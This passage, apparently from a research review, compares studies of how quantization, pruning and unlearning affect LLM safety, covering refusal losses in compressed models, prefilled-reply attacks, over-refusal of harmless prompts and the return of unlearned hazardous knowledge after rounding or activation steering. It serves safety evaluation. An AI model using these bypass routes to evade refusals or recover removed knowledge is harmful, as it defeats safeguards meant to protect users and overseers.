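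Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures within each of six models. All 36 pairings of measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, nearly every pairing would split this way by chance, because all six models would show the same sign only about 3% of the time. The result gives no support for using quality as a substitute for a safety test, but it doesn't establish that the two move in opposite directions in some models.

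### What the large falls mean

The falls in the table above come from a program that searches each reply for about 15 typical refusal phrases. It missed many of the compressed models' refusals because they used unusual wording. In the phrase search, Llama-3.2-1B's refusals fell from 93.6% to 25.5% in the GPTQ build, but the judging model classified 55.7% of the same replies as refusals, a fall of 44.3 points. For Phi-2's GPTQ build, the phrase search found 3.2% refusals and the judging model found 41.9%.

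The explanation for the fall depends on which count is right. Random reversals alone can't push a refusal rate from 93.6% to below 50%, so a fall to 25.5% would show a real shift toward compliance. A fall to 55.7% could in principle come from a model that reversed 44% of its decisions at random. Harmless prompts would help to distinguish the two explanations, since random reversals should make a model refuse many more of them, but Kadadekar didn't test refusal of harmless requests. The study's "over-refusal" category requires a drop in quality and a rise in refusals, but it also counts refusals of harmful prompts.

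The phrase search is especially unreliable for Mistral-7B. In its Q4_K_M build, the judge counted 65 percentage points more refusals than the phrase search. Three of the ten rows in the table are for Mistral, and a modest change in how the model phrases its refusals could produce falls of 11 to 16 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers from the safety tests and agreed with the first on 89.9%. None of the ten builds changed category, so the falls don't depend on one judge. However, no human checked the labels.

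Some of the falls are also small for a test of this size. Banterhearts gives 18.3 points as the smallest change in safety that the tests could reliably detect. Only five of the nine hidden-danger builds had larger falls: the AWQ and GPTQ builds of the two Llama models and the GPTQ build of Phi-2.

It is also odd that compression would improve a model's writing. The same technical report attributes Llama-3.2-1B's higher scores to the model writing full harmful answers instead of short refusals. That can't be the main reason, because the quality scores came from ordinary tasks, which gave the model little to refuse. A companion report, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), instead calls the gains artifacts of degenerate, repetitive output. If so, the two builds with the largest falls were partly broken, and a better quality test might have detected the damage. Phi-2's GPTQ build is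 a more convincing case of hidden danger. It still answered 54.4% of questions correctly on a broad exam-style benchmark and 71.0% on a school science test, despite refusing much less often.

The GGUF builds ran in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in another, so Banterhearts acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of the program from that of the format when comparing formats. The two programs might, for instance, put different markers around the user's turn, which can affect refusal.

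Other results suggest that AWQ isn't generally this harmful. Kaya's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks only 1 point more often than the original, well within the margin of error, while Kadadekar's AWQ build of the same model refused 22.7 points less often. The two tests also used different prompts and ways of counting, so the program may not fully explain the gap. But this evidence doesn't support the technical report's advice never to use AWQ or GPTQ where safety is critical.

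### A screen based on the wording of refusals

An original model tends to open most of its refusals with the same few words. Kadadekar noticed that as refusals became rarer in the damaged builds, they also became longer and their openings more varied. In Llama-3.2-1B's GPTQ build, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

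The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) turns this drift into a score. It uses the changes in four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share with an opening that no other refusal has, the overall variety of openings, and the average length. The score is

$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$, rescaled so that it runs from 0 to 1 across all the builds, and $w_i$ is a weight proportional to how strongly that feature correlated with the loss of refusal. Builds that score below 0.10 count as low-risk, and the rest go on to a direct safety test. This put 23 of the 45 compressed builds in the low-risk group, and none of the ten dangerous or nearly dangerous ones was among them.

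That perfect result came from the same data used to set the weights and the cutoff. Kadadekar therefore repeated the calculation 45 times, each time leaving out one build, recomputing the weights from the other 44 and scoring the missing one. The screen again caught all ten. However, when the AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B was left out, the GPTQ build of the same model was still among the 44. The four features and the cutoff, which had been chosen after seeing all the data, also stayed the same. A stricter test would leave out whole models, or apply the screen unchanged to builds from another study. Kadadekar says that users must recalibrate the screen before applying it elsewhere.

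A simpler rule does almost as well as the screen on these builds. Sending every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build for a safety test, based on format alone, would catch all ten dangerous builds and leave 22 builds in the low-risk group, one fewer than the screen. This rule also benefits from hindsight, but it shows that catching all ten is weak evidence for the screen when most of the dangerous builds share a format.

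The screen and the phrase search also both depend on how a model words its refusals. If a compressed model still refuses but in new words, the phrase search will count fewer refusals and the screen will show drift, so the two can agree even when no refusal has been lost. The screen also does not save much work. A developer has to send the model harmful prompts and collect the replies to see how it words its refusals, and a judge could then count the refusals in those replies. Kadadekar compared the screen with the raw change in refusal rate, which caught only eight of the ten. It is unclear how that measure could miss any, since a fall of at least 10 points is part of the definition.

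### Audits that found smaller or mixed changes

In the first version of their audit, Kharinaev and colleagues applied four quantization methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To choose the 1,067 test questions, they asked GPT-4o how likely a model would be to refuse each candidate, then removed poor questions by hand. A judge model labelled the answers and agreed with human raters 92% of the time.

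At 4 bits, the safest method depended on the model. With QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded, the share of safe answers rose by 0.2 points for Llama but fell by 8.4 for Mistral. AWQ lowered the share by 3.6 points for Llama and 1.7 for Mistral. At 2 bits, the share fell for every build tested, by 4.0 to 14.7 points. A later version of the audit covers 66 quantized variants, and Kaya reports that no method was consistently the safest.

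Five linguists also rated some of the Llama answers, using separate categories for unsafe answers and for gibberish or repeated text. With the 2-bit method QuIP#, safe answers fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and gibberish or repeated text rose from 0.7% to 6.3%, each accounting for about half of the drop. A study with only two categories would have to count gibberish and repeated text as either safe or unsafe, and that choice would change the measured loss of safety.

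*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports an extreme case. After quantization with SmoothQuant, 99.8% of Gemma-7B's replies to harmful prompts were invalid and none were unsafe, so a test that counted only unsafe replies would have given the model a perfect score. With AWQ and GPTQ, the same model's share of safe replies rose by less than a percentage point, which is smaller than the variation the paper reports for the original model.

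Kharinaev and colleagues also found that a test of safety *knowledge* can miss the loss of refusal. They tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal direction deliberately removed. Its safe answers to open-ended questions fell from 93.1% to 63.3%. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safe behavior, it scored 73.9%, the same as the original model. Its score on questions about illegal activities rose from 46.4% to 70.5%. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* found that general quality scores also failed to reveal the loss of refusals when compression affected a model's temporary memory of the conversation instead of its weights.

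Prasad and Pal (2026) ran the largest of these audits by number of replies, reported in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, over six settings from 0 to 1. Six judging models labelled about 322,000 replies.

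At 4 bits, the share of successful attacks stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which was the most vulnerable at full precision. Attacks on it succeeded 18.5% of the time before compression and 36.0% after. If compression reversed decisions at random, it would have to reverse about 28% of them to produce that rise. The other models presumably started below 18.5%, where random reversals would also raise the success rate. Most of them showed no rise, which suggests that such reversals were rare or that something offset them.

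Temperature mostly affected consistency. At the highest setting, the rate at which vulnerable models changed their decision on a prompt reached 53.0%, even when average attack success changed only modestly. An audit that collects one reply per prompt can't detect this instability. The combined effect of quantization and high temperature was generally no larger than the sum of their separate effects, although Prasad and Pal had expected that the two might make each other worse.

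### Small models and pruned ones

Small models tend to have the worst results. In Kadadekar's study, the 1B Llama lost far more refusals under AWQ and GPTQ than the two 7B models did. *MOMAT* (2026) found that quantization raised attack success by 4.4 and 3.0 points on two sets of harmful prompts in a 7B model, but lowered it by 0.7 and 2.0 points in a 13B model. *MOMAT* concludes that small models have less spare capacity to absorb the damage, though two models are too few to establish an effect of size.

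In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) wrote the beginning of a compliant answer into the model's own turn and let GGUF builds continue it, according to Kaya. At 2 bits, the failures were concentrated in the smallest models. This test measures how easily someone can bypass refusal, which may change even if the model still refuses the same requests when it starts its own reply.

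There is much less evidence on pruning. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the smallest weights quickly weakened refusal in some small models. However, Gemma-2-2B lost at most 2% of its safety with a fifth of its weights removed, so small size alone doesn't make a model fragile. The paper attributes the losses to safety behavior depending on some of the small weights that this kind of pruning removes. Von Rad and colleagues also reported safety scores for pruned models, but those scores combine refusal of harmful requests with over-refusal, so they don't show whether pruning weakens refusal of harmful requests.

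### The signs side by side

In the table below, a positive number in the third column means more refusals or safe replies to harmful prompts, or fewer successful attacks. A positive number in the last column means more refusals of harmless prompts. All changes are in percentage points, and a blank means the study did not measure that change.

| Study and model | Compression | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
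|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar: six models | Q4_K_M, 4.85 bits | at most 2.7 either way | |
| Kadadekar: Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4 bits | −68.2 (phrases), −44.3 (judge) | |
| Kadadekar: Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4 bits | −15.9 | |
| Kharinaev and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4 bits | −3.6 | |
| Kharinaev and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B | QUIK, 4 bits | +0.2 | |
| Kharinaev and colleagues: Mistral-7B | QUIK, 4 bits | −8.4 | |
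| Kharinaev and colleagues: Mistral-7B | QuIP#, 2 bits | −14.7 | |
| Prasad and Pal: seven of nine models | AWQ, 4 bits | no change or a rise | |
| Prasad and Pal: SmolLM3-3B | AWQ, 4 bits | −17.5 | |
| *MOMAT*: a 7B model | quantization | −4.4 and −3.0 | |
| *MOMAT*: a 13B model | quantization | +0.7 and +2.0 | |
| *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*: Gemma-2-2B | 20% pruned | −2.0 at most | |
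| Kaya: Llama-3.2-3B | simple rounding, 4 bits | +10.3 | +5.7 |
| Kaya: Qwen2.5-3B | simple rounding, 4 bits | +2.3 | −1.0 |
| Kaya: Qwen3-4B | simple rounding, 4 bits | −3.8 | −8.6 |

All the very large changes are falls, but that alone doesn't show that compression biases models toward compliance. Most of these models refused nearly everything harmful before compression, so there was little room for a rise. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 93.1% of the questions from Kharinaev and colleagues, so it could have gained at most 7 points. Randomly reversing only about 4% of its decisions would produce the 3.6-point fall seen with AWQ. As in the example of 5% random flips, when a model's score starts near 100%, almost any disturbance will look like a loss of safety. On harder prompts, which the original refuses about half the time, the refusal rate can move substantially in either direction.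 In Kaya's test, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of the jailbreaks, and its 4-bit copy complied with fewer.

Reply length can matter as much as the choice of prompts. A reply may open with a warning and then begin to help, so a judge shown only the first part may call it a refusal. Kaya stopped replies after 128 tokens. The judge disagreed with human labels on 27.9% of the replies that were cut off, compared with 12.9% of those that ended on their own. Small changes in refusal rates are hard to interpret when the judge errs this often, particularly if compression also makes replies longer.

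These results provide little evidence about the largest chat models. Kadadekar tested models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and warns against applying the findings to models with 13 billion or more.

Of the tests compared here, only Kaya's measured refusal of both harmful prompts and harmless ones, which were written in the style of jailbreaks. After compression, Llama-3.2-3B refused more of both kinds of prompt, while Qwen3-4B refused fewer of both, although its change on harmful prompts was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither model changed in the way expected of one that had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. A test with only harmful prompts would have made the compressed Llama model look safer than the original, even though part of the change was extra caution toward legitimate questions.

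## Before-and-after tests of unlearned models

In unlearning, the developer chooses the training objective, which largely determines whether the model responds to questions about the forgotten material with broken text, a wrong fact or a refusal. Compression can also unintentionally make a chat model refuse more or less often.

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. TOFU has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the pairs, then make it unlearn those about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. In MUSE, the model must unlearn either the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology and other fields.

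Even a model that never saw the forget set may invent answers to questions about it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, examined a Llama 2 model that had learned only about the authors in TOFU's retain set. When asked about another author's parents, who were a civil engineer and an unemployed woman, it wrote that they were a makeup artist and a research scientist. GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers to forget-set questions to be hallucinations. Kang and colleagues' blind-guess theory would predict this, because TOFU pairs its questions with definite answers. An unlearning method that imitated retraining perfectly would therefore still push errors toward plausible inventions.

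### Making the answer less probable

Gradient ascent minimizes

$$\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the original answer to a forget-set question $x$. This quantity has no lower limit, so training can go on damaging the model long after the answer has gone. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, gradient ascent alone brought the MUSE scores for reciting and answering questions about the forget set to zero. The score on questions about the retain set also fell to zero. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found the same collapse and calls the apparent success misleading. Developers therefore usually add a second loss that preserves the model's behavior on the retain set.

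Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler version. It minimizes

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a setting. At first this pushes the answer down as hard as gradient ascent does, but the push weakens as the answer becomes less probable. With $\beta = 1$, it has fallen to 2% of its initial strength by the time the answer's probability is a hundredth of the original. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still at 77%. On MUSE, NPO without a retain loss also reduced all three scores to zero.

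With a retain loss, models trained with gradient ascent or NPO can still write, but not always well. One of Yuan and colleagues' gradient ascent models correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then repeated the word "work" over and over. An NPO model gave the wrong name for an author it had been trained to forget, in a fluent sentence that repeated the birthplace and date from the question.

Neither objective says what should replace the answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, trace both the gibberish and the hallucinations to this gap, since the lost probability can go to any other token. At the start of training, however, its destination is fairly predictable. Suppose a model completes a sentence about someone's job with "carpenter" 60% of the time, "joiner" 30% and other words 10%. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) assumes that unlearning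 lowers only the score of the forgotten word. If that word had probability $p_t$ and the runner-up had $p_s$, the runner-up's new probability approaches

$$\frac{p_s}{1-p_t}.$$

"Joiner" would rise to $0.30/0.40 = 75\%$, and the model would still reveal what the person does. The assumption probably understates the effect, because the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ also raises the scores of other words in proportion to their current probabilities, so "joiner" should gain probability relative to the rest too.

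Experiments support this account of the early stage. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) sampled alternative answers from the original model and tracked their probabilities during unlearning. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of the most likely alternatives, which tended to be rephrasings of the forgotten answer. These alternatives stayed probable under NPO, but their probability later collapsed under gradient ascent. In *ReLearn* (2025), Llama 2's second choice became its first choice after NPO, whereas gradient ascent spread the probability over random tokens. Gemma had originally given nearly all its probability to one token, so it had no strong second choice and the probability went to random tokens.

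The final state is harder to predict. *ReLearn* describes a fairly even spread over random tokens, but Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found extreme concentration on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones. They also added a fifth option, "I don't know", to WMDP's biology questions. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO chose it often, but they chose it about as often when it read "I like the weather in California." When Gu and colleagues shuffled the positions of the options, NPO's rates fell to 19.2% for "I don't know" and 17.7% for the irrelevant sentence, close to the 20% expected by chance. The models had favored the last slot rather than admitted ignorance, much as the 4-bit model favored slot A in Khan and colleagues' test.

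### Labels for a forgotten image class

The runner-up arithmetic also gives a prediction for image classifiers. If a network rates a photograph 70% lynx, 25% cat and 5% dog, lowering only the "lynx" score until its probability is near zero leaves 83% cat and 17% dog. After unlearning, the network should label most lynx photographs as cats, because cats look similar, even if the training data contained far more dogs. Class frequency would matter only through any bias toward common classes that the original network already had.

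A network retrained without lynxes might behave differently. If its features fit lynxes poorly, Kang and colleagues' work on unfamiliar inputs suggests that its predictions would drift toward the overall mix of training labels, which favors the most common class. If a developer instead trains the network toward chosen replacement labels, it should assign lynx images to those labels.

These are predictions, not measurements. A good test would be to unlearn a class whose closest relative is rare, then count how many of the unlearned class's images the model assigns to that relative and how many to the most common class. The relative needs to be rare because the two explanations predict the same label when it is common.

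### Scrambled activations and trained refusals

A method called RMU changes the model's activations instead of its answers. In simple form, its loss on the forget set is

$$\lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at one layer, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets the length. Training pushes the activations for hazardous biology toward a meaningless point, while a second loss protects other topics. RMU had the best overall balance between forgetting and preserving ability among the existing methods that Gu and colleagues tested on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its typical output is a fluent invention. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, the RMU model made up a description, whereas the NPO model repeated tokens.

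The fourth objective trains the refusal directly, by minimizing

$$-\log p(\text{"I don't know"} \mid x).$$

Gu and colleagues asked models open-ended questions from WMDP's biology set and counted refusals. If a model refused, they asked a follow-up question to see whether it would refuse again. BLUR is another method that scrambles activations.

| Model | Refused at first | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
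| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, is the clearest evidence that the training objective determines how an unlearned model replies. Its loss has the same form as RMU's, but it replaces the random direction $u$ with the activations of a model declining to answer, taken from 20 prompts the RMU model had refused. Refusals rose from 1.4% to 60.9%. ReVa also adds training on top of RMU, so a stricter comparison would give the RMU model the same amount of extra training toward a random direction.

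Refusal training alone often hides knowledge without removing it. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained this way frequently gave "I don't know" responses, yet still scored well on multiple-choice questions on the same material. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, found that such a model output much of the information it was meant to forget once its reply began with "The answer is:".

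Yang and colleagues therefore separate the deletion from the reply. They use the scores $z_v$ that a model gives to all possible next tokens to compute

$$E = -\log \sum_v e^{z_v}.$$

A high value is meant to indicate that the model has no confident answer. The method trains the model to have high values on the forget set and triggers a refusal when the value crosses a threshold. The reported gains across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP average 24.57% for Llama and 33.27% for Qwen. Those averages combine several measures, so they don't show how often the models refuse.

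Scholten and colleagues' method, Partial Model Collapse, samples several replies to a forget-set question, favors those that share the least wording with the model's original reply, and trains the model on the chosen one. It never trains against the original answer. Repeating this process narrows the range of replies, as happens when models train on generated text. On TOFU, it removed more of the forgotten information than the six methods they compared it with, with similar or better general ability.

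The new replies were hallucinations, gibberish or generic refusals such as "The answer is not available". The method rewards replies only for differing from the old ones, which all three kinds do. Scholten and colleagues suggest that rewarding generic refusals or penalizing invented facts could steer the result.

### Nearby questions that should still have answers

Unlearning also changes answers to questions outside the forget set. Yuan and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn 20 real people, used a retain loss meant to preserve its answers about another 20, and tested it on 20 more. The table shows scores on these last 20 people, TriviaQA (short trivia questions) and MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam). All the unlearned models in the table were trained with a retain loss.

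| Training objective | Other people (0 to 1) | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.61 | 51.1 | 63.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 7.4 | 58.8 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.0 | 53.5 |
| Uniform spread over the vocabulary | 0.49 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0.00 | 24.8 | 62.5 |
| "I don't know" with answer preservation | 0.53 | 33.6 | 62.0 |

The score is a harmonic mean of several measures, so a value near zero on any one of them pulls the score to zero. The model given "I don't know" training could therefore score zero without refusing every question about other people. But the spillover was severe. On TOFU, too, the model gave stock refusals to most questions about authors it was supposed to remember, and its answers about them worsened at nearly the same rate as its answers about the forgotten authors.

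Yuan and colleagues explain that this training mainly raises the probability of a refusal to any question that resembles the forget set, and hardly lowers the probability of the original answers. An ordinary retain loss keeps the right answer probable but doesn't stop a refusal from becoming even more probable. Their answer-preservation loss penalizes the model when the probability of a refusal to a retain-set question rises relative to that of the right answer. This raised the score from 0.00 to 0.53.

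The damage also depends on the format of the questions. TriviaQA suffered far more than MMLU, and Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because its short questions and answers look like the forget set. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) found a similar pattern in small models trained on invented biographies. After the models unlearned some question-and-answer pairs, their accuracy on questions about unrelated people fell by 25%, but their ability to complete those people's biographies fell by only 10%. A developer who checks for side effects with a multiple-choice exam could therefore miss most of them.

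Unlearning can also make a model less likely to use certain words in unrelated text. If a model unlearns that a certain John Doe is a carpenter, it should still use the word "carpenter" in other contexts. Scholten and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to words from TOFU's forget set in ordinary Wikipedia text. NPO lowered this probability by 0.12 on average compared with a model that had never seen the forget set, and for some words it fell from nearly 1 to almost 0. Partial Model Collapse caused no systematic shift.

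NPO can even reveal the answers it was meant to remove. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 of the forgotten questions into multiple-choice questions and picked the option to which the model gave the lowest probability. Where NPO had made one option extremely improbable, that option was often the right answer. A model that had never learned the fact would not systematically give the right answer such a low probability.

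### Frequent facts and other languages

The long-tail theory predicts that rare facts disappear first, and unlearning experiments support it more clearly than compression experiments did. Krishnan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, in which one group appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. They then made the models unlearn questions about people from either the frequent or the infrequent group.

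In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about the forgotten employers fell below 20% for both groups. When Krishnan and colleagues instead gave the model the beginning of a biography to continue, it still scored about 20 points higher for the frequent group. The employers were assigned at random, so lucky guesses can't explain this difference, although they may explain part of the rare facts' advantage in Wu and colleagues' compression tests. After refusal training, however, biography completion stayed at 98% or above for both groups, which again suggests the model had learned a new reply and kept the facts.

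Krishnan and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, on capitals, book authors and other facts from Wikipedia. The frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. At a similar loss of general ability, the model forgot rare facts more thoroughly than frequent ones. It either still gave the frequent facts when questions were reworded or, when those answers changed, kept almost all of the facts in a true-or-false test. Frequent real-world facts may also be easier to infer from other knowledge, so the invented biographies are cleaner evidence that repetition matters. Under gradient ascent, larger GPT-2 models lost the answers to questions but kept more of the biographies than smaller ones did.

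Training a model to withhold a fact in one language may not stop it from giving that fact in another. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught the facts to Qwen2.5-7B in one language, then trained it to prefer translated versions of "I don't know" over the right answers. When the model had learned the facts in English, unlearning in English lowered its score on English questions from 93 to 3. Unlearning in German lowered the English score by only 17 points, and unlearning in Chinese lowered it by 7.

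When the model had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning in English lowered its score on Turkish questions by 55 points out of 99. It had scored only 11 on English questions before unlearning. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it could represent the facts when asked in English but struggled to express them. Unlearning generally carried over best between languages that share a script or family, and from languages common in pretraining data. Scores on the retain set changed very little. The score measures only whether a reply matches the right answer, so it doesn't show whether the models refused to answer in the other languages or made something up.

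Much of the forgotten knowledge was still recoverable. Xiang and colleagues measured how unlearning had shifted the model's activations for a different set of authors, then reversed that shift while the model answered questions about the forgotten authors. On English questions, this restored over half of the lost performance in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma. They tuned the strength of the correction on the forget set itself, so these figures are upper estimates. Random shifts of equal size restored much less.

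### Forgotten answers that return after rounding

Quantizing a model can also reverse unlearning, even when no one is trying to. Zhang and colleagues used unlearning to remove the MUSE texts from language models and then quantized the models. At full precision, the models unlearned using methods with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. At 4 bits, they kept 83%. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference.

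The table gives their results for the Harry Potter novels, first at full precision and then after simple 4-bit rounding. "Recitation" measures how closely the model continues passages from the novels. The other two columns give scores for answers to questions about the novels and about the retain set.

| Model | Recitation | Forget-set questions | Retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 / 85.3 | 59.4 / 36.8 | 66.9 / 50.5 |
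| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 / 13.6 | 28.9 / 24.1 | 74.5 / 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on the retain set | 0.0 / 17.9 | 2.9 / 33.7 | 44.2 / 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original on the retain set | 13.0 / 75.6 | 15.1 / 34.6 | 33.7 / 51.3 |
| NPO, training on the retain set | 0.4 / 66.0 | 13.4 / 31.9 | 58.6 / 53.2 |
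| NPO, staying close to the original on the retain set | 12.4 / 70.9 | 13.7 / 34.2 | 35.1 / 50.4 |

Recitation is the best test here because, at 4 bits, the original and the retrained model differ by 72 points on it but by only 13 on the forget-set questions. Three of the four methods with a retain loss produced models that were much closer to the quantized original than to the retrained model after rounding. Their scores on the retain set also moved to within 3 points of the quantized original's, so rounding seems to have undone both the forgetting and the side effects of unlearning. Gradient ascent alone withstood rounding only because there was nothing left to recover. On the news articles, AWQ and GPTQ gave much the same results as simple rounding.

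Zhang and colleagues explain the return by the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning methods use low learning rates and a retain loss to avoid damaging the model. On a grid with a step of 0.1, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.50 to 0.52 rounds back to 0.5. An 8-bit grid over the same range has steps one sixteenth as large, about 0.006, so the same change covers roughly three steps and mostly survives. No training takes place, so the elasticity theory isn't needed to explain the return.

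This account is incomplete. As with the small weight changes from fine-tuning, rounding should erase most of the changes from unlearning but enlarge the rest, leaving the average about the same. Many small, coordinated changes would then become a few large, scattered ones. If forgetting depends on the coordination, as it may, other disturbances of similar size could also bring answers back. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) fits this interpretation. Its method trains a model so that forgetting holds across a wide range of nearby weight settings, and the forgetting largely survives 4-bit rounding.

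Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, makes larger changes to fewer parts of the network by raising the learning rate and updating only the modules that matter most to the forget set. For NPO with the loss that keeps the model close to the original, SURE cut recitation of the novels at 4 bits from 70.9 to 16.1. It did not make the model forget what happens in them, as the score on forget-set questions rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9. The retain-set score dropped from 50.4 to 34.9.

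More recent methods have had better results:

- Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, update only the layers where the forget set has a large gradient compared with the retain set. They report less recovery at 8 and 4 bits than with competing methods. At full precision, though, their gradient-ascent version left more memorized text in GPT-2 than SURE did (30.2 against 21.4 on a 100-point scale), while preserving more general ability.
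- *KUDA* (2026) changes internal representations, as RMU does. It found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, including on WMDP, although 4-bit rounding cost some general ability.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also kept memorization low on both MUSE datasets after 4-bit quantization.

Rounding therefore brings back forgotten answers only with some unlearning methods. Good forgetting at full precision doesn't show that a method avoids this problem. In *DurableUn* (2026), the method that forgot best on TOFU was also the most fragile at 4 bits, while accuracy on the retain set barely changed.

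The way a developer stores the update also affects how the model behaves. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* proposes training small add-on matrices, called adapters, as a remedy, but *DurableUn* found the recovery in models with adapters. It also reports that a model behaves differently once the developer has merged the adapter into the main weights, so a test of the adapter version may not predict how the merged and quantized model will behave.

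## Tests that separate a direction from random change

A compressed chat model may refuse less often than its original for any of three reasons. The model may tend to refuse less after almost any change to its weights. The change may simply have been large. Or the rounding errors in that particular build may happen to reduce refusals, while those in another build of the same model could increase them. Most audits of refusal only compare an original with its compressed copies, which can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, an experimenter also has to change the weights by the same amount in other ways and measure how many answers change without any compression.

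### Answers that change without compression

Computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different totals. This can change which option a model chooses when two options score almost the same. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured how often this happens in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They used two models from Cloudflare that choose one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. The table shows how many of the same 2,400 decisions changed. vLLM, like llama.cpp, is a program for running models.

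| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit weights | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit weights | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit weights | 20 | 22 |
| A different program, 16-bit weights | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Number of inputs processed together | 8 | 15 |
| Low-level code for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantization (two builds) | 21 and 51 | 25 and 39 |
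| 4-bit quantization (two builds) | 139 and 139 | 84 and 136 |

The 4-bit builds changed far more decisions than any of the other causes did, but the mildest 8-bit builds changed barely more than a restart did. Many audits run the original in one program and the copy in another, so they will count some changes caused by the difference between programs as effects of quantization.

Restarting a model affects which near-tied decisions flip more than it affects how many flip. Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit build of the 27B model three times. The runs differed from each other on 4 to 22 decisions, but from the original model on 137, 139 and 137.

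Drift can also be zero. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) reran a small decision model called Laya with different batch sizes and a different input order, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed. They used one graphics card and one program throughout.

Ratings from the 4-bit builds of the 9B model moved slightly toward the middle of the scale, by 0.013 to 0.129 of a point. Noise could also produce this apparent direction of failure, because a rating at the end of a scale can only move inward.

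### Two opposite shifts at 4 bits

Kaya tested three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and set the main predictions before collecting the relevant data. Regenerating 100 replies from the same weights gave identical text every time for the two models checked, so serving drift played no part.

The 8-bit copies provided a second baseline. They predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals, but only 7 to 35% of their replies matched the originals' word for word. A tiny change in a model can alter one early word of a reply, which then changes the words that follow. This explains why labels changed in these copies without a net shift, and it is why Kaya didn't treat changed labels alone as evidence of an effect.

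In one test, Kaya supplied the start of the models' replies to 562 harmful requests and counted how often the models went on to produce harmful content. In the other, the models wrote their entire replies to 400 jailbreak prompts. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of harmful or compliant replies.

| Model | Reply started for the model, 8-bit | Reply started for the model, 4-bit | Model opens its own reply, 4-bit |
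|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | **+6.2** | −2.3 |
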